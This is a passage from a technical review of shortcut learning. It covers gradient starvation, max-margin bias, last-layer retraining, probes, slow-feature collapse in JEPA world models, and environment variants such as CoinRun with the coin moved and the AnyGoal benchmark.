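Suppose a shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of examples and a network has so far learned only the shortcut. Its weight stops growing when the pull of the majority balances that of the exceptions, which happens at margins of +2.94 and −2.94 (the logarithm of 95/5). Each majority example then contributes 0.05 and each exception 0.95. A core feature that is right for every example gets a total pull of

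0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095,

compared with 0.5 at the start. Half of what remains comes from the 5% of examples that contradict the shortcut. If there were no exceptions, the margin would keep growing and the pull on the core feature would shrink towards zero.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes frequent features starving rare ones. Under the formal definition in *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020), feature i starves feature j if making i stronger lowers the trained network's response to j. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequral strength in a very wide network trained with cross-entropy and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Because the definition applies at the end of training, the network's response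 to the weaker feature stays reduced rather than just developing later.

Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated this effect with two classes of points that form interlocking curves in a plane. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network learned a nearly straight boundary and ignored the vertical coordinate. Neither longer training, dropout, weight decay nor a different optimiser restored the curved boundary.

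They also tested a penalty on the network's outputs, called spectral decoupling, which stops confident examples from dropping out of the gradient. On Colored MNIST, where the usual link between colour and label is reversed at test time, it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%. The penalty did not stop the network from learning colour. When the test images contained only colour, networks trained with and without it both had 9.4% accuracy. But the penalised network was less confident about colour, so the digit's shape could override colour in the prediction.

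There are two reasons for caution about this result. Pezeshki and colleagues used the test environment to choose the strength of the penalty. A quarter of the labels in this dataset are also deliberately wrong, so colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. An ordinary network therefore relies on colour partly because doing so gives a lower training loss.

#### How exceptions rescue the core feature

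LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyze the whole course of training in a network with one hidden ReLU layer, without assuming that its kernel stays fixed. The input has d numbers, each −1 or +1. The label depends on the core feature, which is whether the first two numbers differ (the XOR function). The third number is the shortcut, and it agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of cases. Neither of the first two numbers alone is correlated with the label, so the core feature is harder to learn than the shortcut.

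Training goes through two main phases.

1. The shortcut's weights grow exponentially. The core feature's weights can grow at a similar rate, but the push that starts them off is smaller by a factor of about √d. The network soon predicts from the shortcut alone.
2. Most examples now have large margins, so their gradients shrink. The shortcut grows more slowly, and the core feature almost stops growing.

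If λ is small enough (it must shrink faster than 1/log d), the shortcut still dominates after as much training as the network would need to learn XOR without a shortcut. Accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions.

In simulations with a fixed, larger share of exceptions, the network does eventually classify both groups correctly, though it also keeps the shortcut in a separate set of units. The shortcut's weights first grow too large, then the exceptions push them back down, and some hidden units begin to learn XOR.

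For a simplified model of a single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the rate at which the core feature grows once the shortcut has settled:

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ).

By this formula, the core feature grows about three times more slowly when 1% of examples are exceptions than when 5% are, and about twenty times more slowly when 0.1% are. The full network may behave differently because the formula leaves out interactions between units.

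These results support the older accounts of gradient starvation and simplicity bias, but the more extreme version of simplicity bias needs correcting. The theory predicts that networks neglect the core feature entirely when exceptions are very rare. With more exceptions, this neglect can be just a stage of training. A separate theorem in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also shows that very wide networks learn the spurious feature faster early in training when that feature is both common and strong.

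### Geometric and statistical skews

All these mechanisms need the core feature to be in some way harder or weaker than the shortcut. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* whether a classifier would still use a spurious feature if the task were as easy as possible. In their tasks, the core feature completely determines the label, and a linear boundary is enough. The spurious feature has only two values, is sometimes wrong, and is linked to the core feature only through the label. They found two reasons why even a linear classifier fails.

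#### A max-margin example

The first reason is geometric. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, a linear classifier trained for long enough approaches the max-margin solution, the boundary farthest from its nearest training example. Equivalently, this solution has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 in favour of its own class.

Let w₁ be the weight on the core feature and w₂ the weight on the background, which is +1 or −1. Among positive examples with the usual background (+1), suppose the hardest has a core value of 0.5. Among the few with the unusual background (−1), suppose the hardest has a core value of 2. Negative examples mirror these. The weights must satisfy

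0.5w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1.

A classifier that ignores the background needs w₁ = 2, so its weight vector has length 2 and the nearest example is 0.5 from the boundary. The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.6. This weight vector has length 1, which doubles the distance to 1. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the background, even though the core feature alone separates the training data perfectly.

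Relying on the background causes errors when the background changes. A positive example with a core value of 0.5 and the unusual background gets a score of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the network misclassifies it. The same happens to every positive example with that background and a core value below 0.75.

The classifier relies on the background because the hardest example has a core value of 0.5 in the majority but 2 in the minority, where the background is unusual. If the hardest minority example also had a core value of 0.5, the best solution would be w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0. A small group is likely to lack hard examples because it contains fewer examples overall. Consistent with this, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate handwritten digits grow with the number of training images. Separating the minority alone therefore takes smaller weights than separating the whole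 training set, and the classifier can use the spurious feature to separate the majority.

#### Slow correction

The second reason is that the background correlates with the label, so gradient descent gives it weight early in training, even where the max-margin solution ignores it. Suppose the core feature always equals the label (+1 or −1) and the background equals it 95% of the time. The first step of gradient descent moves the core and background weights in the ratio 1 to 0.9, because the background's average product with the label is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Later steps have to remove the background weight, but by then the gradients are small.

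With the exponential loss, a close relative of cross-entropy, the background's weight settles at about 1.47, while the core feature's weight grows only logarithmically with training time. Cutting the ratio of the background's weight to the core feature's from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore takes nearly 1,600 times as much training. The general theorem likewise shows that reliance on the spurious feature declines in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and that the decline is slower when the spurious correlation is stronger.

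To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every training image, one with each value of the spurious feature. They then duplicated the copies whose spurious feature matched the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so they can't alter the geometry. Networks trained on the duplicated data were still less robust to changes in the spurious feature, both on digits and on small colour photographs.

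#### Beyond the margin

It might seem that a different loss would solve the problem, because the growth of margins drives both gradient starvation and the geometric skew. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that it need not. They analyse linear networks trained with squared error on data that form clusters, with large clusters for examples that fit the shortcut and small ones for the exceptions. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and all at distance 1 from the origin, the weight on the direction of cluster k has size

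πₖ / (σ² + πₖ),

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the variance within clusters. Take two clusters with 45% of the data each and two with 5% each. When σ² = 1, the weights are 0.31 for the large clusters and 0.048 for the small ones, a ratio of more than six. When σ² = 0.001, they are 0.998 and 0.980. With almost no spread the network can fit every cluster exactly, and with more spread it has to compromise in favour of the common ones.

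Lim and colleagues also prove that a very strong spectral-decoupling penalty turns the cross-entropy solution into the squared-error solution, which still favours the large clusters. This corrects the view that the pursuit of large margins is the main cause of shortcuts. It also limits what one can conclude from Hermann and colleagues' linear networks, which had little bias towards an amplified feature when classes were balanced. A linear network can still favour a shortcut because of imbalance or geometry.

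Lim and colleagues found that, in a pretrained ResNet-18, shortcut labels for Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, aligned better with the kernel's top eigenfunctions than the true labels did. This agrees with the linear theory, but the test is somewhat circular because they chose the shortcut labels from the network's predictions.

### Is the core feature missing or underweighted?

The high accuracy of Waterbirds networks on birds without a background suggests that starvation is incomplete and that the encoder keeps the core feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this by changing nothing except the final layer:

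1. They trained a ResNet-50 on the ordinary Waterbirds images, without telling it which group an image belonged to.
2. They froze the encoder and threw away the last layer.
3. From a separate validation set they drew the same number of images from each of the four groups, so that the background no longer predicted the bird.
4. They fitted a new linear classifier to the latent vectors of these images, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. They did this for ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

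Retraining the final layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, but it trains the whole network with extra weight on the worst group and needs group labels for the entire training set. Most of the errors in the worst group therefore came from the old final layer.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch, because the encoder had been pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned bird features there. They used stacked images, with an easy digit on top as the shortcut and a harder image below as the core feature. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of cases, a linear classifier could read the core feature from the latent vectors almost as well as if there had been no shortcut. At 100%, the classifier could still read the core feature when the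 lower image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck.

Shah and colleagues tested only the last case, perfect agreement, and found that networks ignore the vehicle completely. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. They also fit LaBonte and Muthukumar's finding that a few exceptions can be enough for a network to retain the core feature.

ImageNet networks tend to classify an image by its texture when texture and shape conflict. A standard ResNet-50 chose the shape in only 21.4% of such cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%, although that network was much less accurate on ordinary photographs. Retraining the last layer had a smaller effect evidently because some of the preference for texture lies in the encoder.

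Later work has largely confirmed the result for the standard benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2022 follow-up in which Izmailov and others found that ordinary training produced latent features about as good as those from specialised methods such as Group DRO. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes last-layer retraining as the state of the art for group robustness in a range of settings.

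The new layer still has to be trained on data balanced across groups, so that the spurious feature stops predicting the label. Some variants seemed to work without such data, by balancing only the classes or by giving more weight to held-out examples with a high loss. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) traces their gains mainly to these procedures happening to balance the groups as well.

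### What a probe can and cannot show

The new linear classifier is an example of a probe, a small model trained to read a property from a network's latent representation. A successful probe shows that the representation contains the information, but not that the network uses it. For example, if the latent vector contains the background b and the bird c, each −1 or +1, and the final layer computes 3b + c, a probe can read c without error, but the output always has the same sign as b. Retraining the final layer changes the weights 3 and 1, so its success is not evidence that the original network relied on the bird.

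*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for analysing the inner workings of networks, adds that a probe may detect only something correlated with the property its designer had in mind, such as word frequency when the target is part of speech. Probes can thus learn shortcuts too. A sufficiently flexible probe can also reach high accuracy by fitting noise.

A large language model can carry the right answer through to its final layer and still output a wrong one. In an experiment from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on that layer found the right answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model had answered incorrectly, about 37 times the chance rate.

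To find out what a network uses, one has to change its internal activity and watch the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does this for a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B, an open language model. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity into features, then ranks the features twice, by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

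Probe accuracy also may not show which layers or parts of a network affect its answer. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text, but single-layer interventions had by far the clearest effect at layer 5. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the representation that corresponded to the objects, but replacing those parts with ones from another image did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count, so a failed probe does not prove that a part of the network is irrelevant.

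The same caution applies to world models, which can encode the position of a block accurately and still predict its movement wrongly.

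## Why does prediction in latent space favour features that do not change?

A JEPA is trained to predict vectors that its own encoder produces, whereas an image classifier is trained to predict labels that people chose in advance. Training can therefore lower a JEPA's prediction error either by improving the predictions or by changing the encoder so that its output is easier to predict. In the extreme case, called collapse, the encoder gives every input the same vector. LeWorldModel's safeguard against collapse still allows an encoder that gives each episode (one continuous recording) its own vector and repeats it for every frame. That vector could represent the wall behind a robot and omit the robot.

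### A zero-loss solution that ignores the moving object

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, constructed an encoder of this kind. In their example, an object moves in front of a background of random noise. The noise differs between episodes but stays fixed within each one. Let sₜ be the latent vector of frame t, aₜ the action and f the predictor. The loss, adapted from an image-training method called VICReg, has three terms:

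- The prediction term is the squared distance between f(sₜ, aₜ) and sₜ₊₁.
- The variance term penalises any coordinate of the vector whose standard deviation across a batch of episodes falls below a threshold γ.
- The covariance term penalises pairs of coordinates that vary together across the batch.

Suppose the encoder copies some of the background's noise values into its vector and ignores everything else. Suppose also that the predictor ignores the action and returns its input unchanged, so that f(s, a) = s.

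1. The noise is the same in the next frame, so sₜ₊₁ = sₜ. The prediction is exactly right and the first term is zero.
2. Each episode has its own noise, so every coordinate varies across the batch. If the noise is strong enough to exceed γ, the second term is zero.
3. Noise values at different pixels are independent, so the third term is zero too, apart from chance correlations in a finite batch.

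The total loss is at its minimum, yet the vector contains no information about the object. The variance and covariance terms can't prevent this because they compare different episodes at the same moment, and no term requires the vector to change during an episode.

Contrastive training has the same solution. It replaces the variance and covariance terms with a comparison between the right answer, s⁺, and a set of wrong ones, called negatives. For a prediction ŝ, the loss is

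−log [ e^sim(ŝ, s⁺) / ( e^sim(ŝ, s⁺) + Σ e^sim(ŝ, s⁻) ) ],

where sim measures similarity and the sum runs over the negatives s⁻. In the version that Sobal and colleagues tested, the negatives come from other episodes. Those episodes have other backgrounds, so a vector that records only the background is enough to tell the right answer from all the wrong ones. More formally, with unlimited negatives this loss reaches its minimum when each prediction matches its target exactly and the vectors spread evenly over a sphere. The copied noise meets both conditions, since it never changes within an episode and Gaussian noise points in every direction equally often.

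To see whether training finds such solutions, Sobal and colleagues simulated a dot moving in a unit square. Each episode had 17 frames, and each action was the dot's next displacement. The background was either noise or a small photograph, and it changed either at every frame or only between episodes. After training a model on a million episodes, they encoded an episode's first frame, ran the predictor forward on the actions, and used a linear probe to read the dot's position from the predicted vectors.

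Both JEPAs located the dot well when the background changed at every frame but failed when it stayed fixed, even after a search of 100 hyperparameter settings for each type and level of noise. A model trained to reconstruct the pixels worked with fixed backgrounds up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot. An inverse-dynamics model, which infers the action from two consecutive frames, did well in every condition.

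Another experiment used three dots and no noise. One dot followed the actions, one moved at random and one stayed still. The table gives the error in each dot's position. Always guessing the centre of the square would give an error of about 0.3.

| Training method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA, VICReg loss | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA, contrastive loss | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
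| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |

The VICReg model was worse than an untrained network at locating the controlled dot. The contrastive model did somewhat better, but it predicted the controlled dot no more accurately than the random dot, so knowing the actions seems to have given it no advantage.

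Sobal and colleagues warned that the result might not extend to richer videos or larger models, but it has since appeared in LeWorldModel. In *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a cube. They trained it again on a version with the same arm, cube and physics but a random photograph behind each episode. With the photographs, planning success fell from 74% to 52%, and the error of a probe for the arm's position rose from 2.7 to 13.0 centimetres. The model had trained on random backgrounds, so unfamiliar scenery can't explain the drop.

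### Noise that drifts

Real backgrounds are seldom completely frozen or completely new at each frame. Light fades, for example, and shadows move. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, studied the cases in between. They gave every pixel its own noise, which evolved (after subtracting its mean) as

ηₜ = αηₜ₋₁ + √(1−α²) ξₜ,

where ξₜ is a fresh random draw. With α = 0 the noise is new in every frame, and with α = 1 it never changes. For values in between, it persists for a correlation time of about τ = −1/ln α frames. An α of 0.94, for instance, gives a τ of roughly 17 frames, the length of one moving-dot episode. They also varied the strength of the noise, σ, and the episode length, T.

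They trained Sobal and colleagues' contrastive JEPA on the moving dot, and a quite different model, DySIB, on 1,000 real videos of a swinging pendulum, with added noise and no actions. DySIB compresses pairs of consecutive frames into a few numbers and predicts the numbers for the next pair. Both models took their negatives from other episodes.

When the noise was new in every frame, probe error stayed close to that of a network trained directly on the true positions or angles. When it was frozen, the error grew with σ until the probe did little better than guessing. This happened with both the dot and the pendulum, so the failure doesn't depend on one architecture or on simulated images.

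DySIB's latent representation had only two dimensions, so Gulati and Nemenman could plot it directly. Without noise, or with noise that changed at every frame, the latent vectors formed a ring, and position on the ring tracked the pendulum's angle. When the noise was frozen throughout each video, the vectors formed a separate cluster for each video instead. Within a cluster, they still traced an arc as the pendulum swung, but the arcs of different videos were not aligned. The encoder had kept some information about the motion, but no single probe could decode it across videos.

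In the moving-dot experiments, the error rose steadily with the correlation time τ. The rise came where τ was about equal to the episode length T, whatever the value of T. Longer episodes therefore help only if the noise changes appreciably within the new length. If the noise is frozen, the extra frames repeat the same background.

### Negatives from the same episode

Gulati and Nemenman's repair changes only the negatives, which now come from other moments in the same episode. All these frames share the frozen background, so the background doesn't help identify the right one. The encoder has to record something that changes during the episode, such as the dot's position.

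With this change, the error under frozen noise for both the dot and the pendulum fell to about the level of the directly trained networks at every noise strength. The pendulum's ring also reappeared.

Error still peaked when the noise had τ close to T. Such noise changes little from one frame to the next, so it is easy to predict, but it changes enough over an episode to distinguish early frames from late ones. It can therefore serve as a shortcut even among frames of the same episode. The peak was barely visible for σ up to about 2 and grew with stronger noise. At σ = 3, longer episodes lowered it roughly as a power of T but never removed it. With negatives from other episodes, the worst error stayed near chance at every episode length.

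These results probably overstate how well the repair would work in practice. For each moving-dot condition, Gulati and Nemenman tried 50 hyperparameter settings and reported the one with the lowest probe error. Someone without the true positions couldn't choose settings this way. The same procedure strengthens the evidence for the original failure, because even the best of 50 settings failed.

The repair also needs episodes that cover a wide range of states. If an object hardly moves, other frames of the same episode provide little contrast. If it moves periodically, the loss may push apart the vectors of two frames in which the object is in the same state. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (2025) earlier proposed mixing same-episode negatives with ordinary ones in an adjustable proportion.

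Gulati and Nemenman left open whether the idea would help models trained without a contrastive loss, such as LeWorldModel. Chen and colleagues partly answered this by adding a contrastive loss with same-episode negatives to LeWorldModel. Planning success on the random-background cube task rose only from 52% to 56%, which is about two more successes if the test set has 50 tasks. On LIBERO-Object, a set of simulated scenes with several objects, it rose from 14% to 34%.

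Chen and colleagues suggest that plain negatives push apart frames that show nearly the same outcome. When they graded each negative by how closely its motion resembled the true motion, success rose to 78% and 54%. This version assumes a still background, since a moving one would distort the motion measurements.

### Does the loss favour collapse or only allow it?

Sobal and colleagues proved that a useless encoder can reach zero loss, which leaves open whether a useful one could do equally well. An appendix to *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a paper on world models that plan at several timescales, addresses this question. It divides the content of a video into three kinds:

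- The background is constant within an episode and differs between episodes.
- The foreground responds to the agent's actions, perhaps with some randomness, as when objects make contact.
- Distractors move unpredictably and don't respond to the agent.

The appendix defines slow-feature collapse as the case where the latent vector depends only on the background and so stays constant throughout every episode. The share of the vectors' total variance that occurs within episodes measures the degree of collapse, and a share of zero means complete collapse.

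The first result generalises Sobal and colleagues' construction to any regulariser that depends only on the distribution of single latent vectors pooled across the dataset. If backgrounds vary continuously between episodes, some encoder can map them onto whatever distribution the regulariser requires, even if the backgrounds are not Gaussian noise. The predictor again copies its input. LeWorldModel's regulariser is of this type, as are the variance and covariance terms in VICReg. A real dataset has finitely many scenes, but a test on a modest batch of vectors can't distinguish them from a continuous range.

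This also explains why LeWorldModel can do well in environments such as Push-T. If every episode has the same background, an encoder that records only the background gives every frame the same vector, which the regulariser prevents. The risk that the encoder records only the background grows with the variety of scenes. Zhang, Terver and colleagues found that 75% of latent variance lay between episodes on DROID, a collection of robot videos from many real scenes, but only 28% on the cube task, which has a fixed scene.

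Their second result is that, for any encoder, the prediction error is at least the variance that remains in the next latent vector once the full state of the scene and the action are known. Suppose random jolts make 5% of the variance in an arm's next position unpredictable. A coordinate with unit variance that records the position then adds at least 0.05 to the loss, while a coordinate that records the background adds nothing. If the background has enough detail to fill every coordinate, an encoder that leaves out the arm has a strictly lower loss than one that includes it.

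If the arm moves exactly as commanded, an encoder that reads the arm's position perfectly can also reach zero loss, and the theorem doesn't show which of the two solutions training will find. The moving dot is close to this case because the action determines its next position, although strong noise makes the dot harder to locate.

In Zhang, Terver and colleagues' own experiments, training reached the collapsed solution. They trained LeWorldModel-style models on DROID at five strengths of the regulariser, with three runs each. In all fifteen runs, swapping in another episode's actions eventually made almost no difference to the predictions. Stronger regularisation delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Within-episode variance ended at about 1% of the total in every run trained past epoch 50. This happened even though the runs used a version of the regulariser that mildly penalises repeated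 vectors within an episode.

In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a deterministic version of the video game Pong. The latent vector had 192 dimensions, ample room for the six numbers that describe the positions and score. At the default settings, a probe recovered the slowly changing score almost perfectly but nothing about the ball or the bats. After a hyperparameter search, the probe recovered the bats well and most of the information about the ball. In a second game, where a running dinosaur has to jump over a cactus, the tuned encoder held little information about either the dinosaur or the cactus.

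Zhang, Terver and colleagues tested whether rewarding vectors for changing would break the tie, by subtracting w‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖² from the loss. Let θ be the share of a feature's change between frames that no predictor can anticipate. With this reward, an encoder that records the feature has a lower loss than one that records the background whenever θ < w. This share is 0 for an arm that moves exactly as commanded and 1/2 for noise that is new in every frame. In a trained model that had avoided collapse, however, the measured θ was 0.51, so a w large enough to favour that model's content would also favour pure noise. In training, the reward kept the vectors from freezing, but the resulting plans were never clearly better than leaving the robot still.

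### Predictable motion and useful backgrounds

"Slow" only approximately describes the features that a JEPA keeps. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that training selects the set of features whose current values reveal the most about that same set's next values, within the capacity of the latent vector. A fixed background does well by this standard because its current value determines its next one. For other features, the result depends on the time step, since a feature that barely changes between adjacent frames may be unpredictable a second later.

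Prediction in latent space can also favour a feature that helps to predict others. Levy and colleagues tested this with image sequences that showed two photographs and a traffic light. The light's next colour was always random, but its current colour could influence which photograph would change next. The stronger this influence, the more accurately a probe could read the light's colour from the latent vector. The vector had only three numbers and the scenes were artificial, so the experiment is evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its size in a large model.

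Distractors that move predictably, such as a clock or a fan, fall outside the definition of slow-feature collapse because the latent vector changes during the episode. Yet they can be as easy to predict as a fixed wall, and the H-JEPA theorem doesn't distinguish them from the background. In one of that paper's simulations, a task-irrelevant dot moved smoothly between occasional random jumps. The lowest level of the model, which predicted over short steps, retained the dot's position, while levels that predicted further ahead lost more of it. Using frames from the same episode as negatives wouldn't stop the model from encoding a clock, and might even encourage it to, because the position of the hands identifies each frame.

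An encoder can avoid slow-feature collapse and still fail to capture velocity, which the predictor needs. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) points out that probes can recover position accurately whether or not a model's latent representation determines velocity.

Finally, a constant feature can be relevant to the task. In another part of the simulation with the distracting dot, the doors between rooms are randomly set open or closed at the start of each episode and stay that way until it ends. They determine which routes the agent can take, but a loss that compares only frames from the same episode does not train the encoder to record them. The inverse-dynamics model in Sobal and colleagues' experiment similarly lost the stationary dot because the dot's position gives no information about the action. In Karmann and colleagues' Pong experiment, an inverse-dynamics model also kept the bats, which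 the actions control, but lost the ball and the score.

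## How do altered environments expose a shortcut?

Probes and held-out error leave open which rule a predictor uses. A tester can find out by putting the predictor in an environment where the right rule and the suspected shortcut give different answers. An environment variant is a version of the training environment with one stated thing changed so that they do. Building one takes four steps:

1. Write the suspected shortcut down as a complete rule, such as "classify by the background" or "always move right".
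2. Find a setting where this rule and the right one disagree.
3. Change the environment just enough to produce that setting.
4. Work out what score each rule would get there.

The scores in step 4 are more informative when the tester reverses the shortcut's correlation with the label than when the tester removes it. In Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can expect to score at most 75%. If the tester gives the test digits random colours, a classifier that uses only colour scores 50%. If the tester instead makes colour match the label in only 10% of images, that classifier scores 10%, and the gap between the two classifiers grows from 25 points to 65. Reversing the correlation also rules out the possibility that the images are merely hard to read, which would push accuracy towards 50% but not below it. Creager, Jacobsen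 and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, report that an ordinarily trained network scored 13.8% on the reversed images, so it must have relied almost entirely on colour.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

An early test of this kind used an agent trained by reinforcement learning, meaning from rewards. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues then put the coin in random places (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

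They call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Either failure can produce a low score, so the score alone is not enough to tell which one occurred.

A high score can also mislead, because an agent that runs to the right will touch some coins by chance. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Even this small advantage may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

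Moving the coin showed that the agent had not learned to go to the coin, but not which rule it had learned instead. It might have learned to go right, or to go to the wall at the end of the level. To distinguish these, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent walked through it in all 114 cases, as an agent that had learned to go right would. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, had picked up a different shortcut. It gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not there was a coin.

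A few exceptions in training helped a great deal, as they do for image classifiers. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent far more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins throughout the level.

### Kinds of variant

Variants differ in what they change, and each kind of change brings its own rival explanation for a failure.

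| Variant | What changes | What a failure suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance shift | A training correlation, such as background with label | The predictor relies on the correlated property | The new inputs are harder to read |
| Mechanism shift | A physical constant, such as mass or friction | The predictor has not adjusted to the new rules | Its inputs did not reveal the new value |
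| Goal shift | Which familiar states and actions occur together | The predictor learned habits of the behaviour policy | Unfamiliar images, a harder task or a poor planner |
| Composition | Several of these at once | The predictor cannot handle the combination | One of the changes is enough by itself |

Moving the coin is a nuisance shift because it breaks the correlation between the end of the level and the reward. A nuisance shift may also make the inputs harder, so a tester can compare it with an equally large change that keeps the correlation. In Waterbirds, this would mean replacing each water scene with another water scene. If accuracy holds after that change but falls when land replaces water, unfamiliar scenery did not cause the drop.

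Failure under a mechanism shift is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because a predictor that had learned the training environment perfectly would fail too. For example, in the one-number environment z′ = 0.2z + 0.6a, the behaviour policy sets a = 0.5z. If the action's effect doubles, so that z′ = 0.2z + 1.2a, the next state under that policy becomes 0.8z. The original rule and the shortcut that ignores the action both still predict 0.5z, an error of 0.3z, so the test doesn't distinguish them.

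A predictor can do better on the variant only if its inputs reveal the constant's new value, for example through a few recent transitions. One control is to train a second predictor with the same inputs on many values of the constant. If the second predictor succeeds on the variant, the inputs contained the necessary information and the original predictor failed to use it.

When a test combines changes, the tester also needs results for each change alone to determine how much of the error comes from their interaction. Suppose a new goal adds 1 unit of error, lower friction adds 1, and the two together add 6. Then 4 of the 6 units come from the interaction.

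Some of these tests need no access to the model's internals. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) presents 43 grid worlds in which a learner first explores without rewards and then acts in an altered version. The test scores only behaviour, so it works for learners with different internal representations. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, recommends two such tests for models trained on recorded video: substituting actions and altering objects.

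### AnyGoal: familiar parts in new combinations

Goal shifts suit world models because the physics stays the same, so a model that has learned the physics should still work. AnyGoal, the benchmark that includes Avoid-T, consists entirely of goal shifts.

Suppose that Push-T had only two distances from the block, near and far, and two directions of movement, towards it and away from it. The expert's logs might contain near–towards, near–away and far–towards. Every value then appears in the logs, but the combination far–away does not. Nam and colleagues call the set of such missing combinations the combinatorial gap. If Cᵗʳ is the set of state–action combinations in the training data, and C^× is the set of all possible combinations of the values that appear there, the gap is C^× minus Cᵗʳ. Their test tasks stay inside C^× but fall largely in parts of it that the training data covers poorly.

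To verify that the parts are familiar, they compare each factor, such as the block's position, with the training data in three ways:

- Range: at least 99% of the variant's values lie between the smallest and largest training values. Angles skip this check because they wrap around.
- Mahalanobis distance: this is the distance from the training average, adjusted for how much the values vary and vary together. At least 95% of the variant's values must be closer than the 99th percentile of the training data.
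- Density: a smoothed histogram estimates how common each value was in training. At least 95% of the variant's values must be more common than the rarest 1% of training values.

Every factor in every variant passed, some narrowly. In one variant, 95.4% of the actions passed the density check, which is constructed so that 99% of the training actions pass.

A separate test applies the density method to the state and action together, to estimate how rare their combinations are. The combined vector has 4 numbers in the simplest environment and 33 in the most complex, where density estimates are much less reliable.

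There are eight variants, each with 400 episodes, built on four standard tasks:

- TwoRoom: an agent walks through a gap between two rooms. In TR-Route it follows a triangular route instead.
- Push-T: in Avoid-T the agent goes to a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T it pushes the block onto the goal shape with the opposite rotation, so that the two form a plus sign. In Push-T Anti-goal it pushes the block away from the goal.
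- Insert-Peg: an arm puts a peg into a slot. In Avoid-Peg it moves around the box without touching the peg, and in Extract-Peg it takes the peg out.
- Cube: a robot moves a cube. In Cube-Hop the arm moves without disturbing the cube, and in Cube-Diagonal it grips the cube by opposite edges.

TR-Route, Avoid-T, Avoid-Peg and Cube-Hop are free-space tasks, and the other four are contact-rich.

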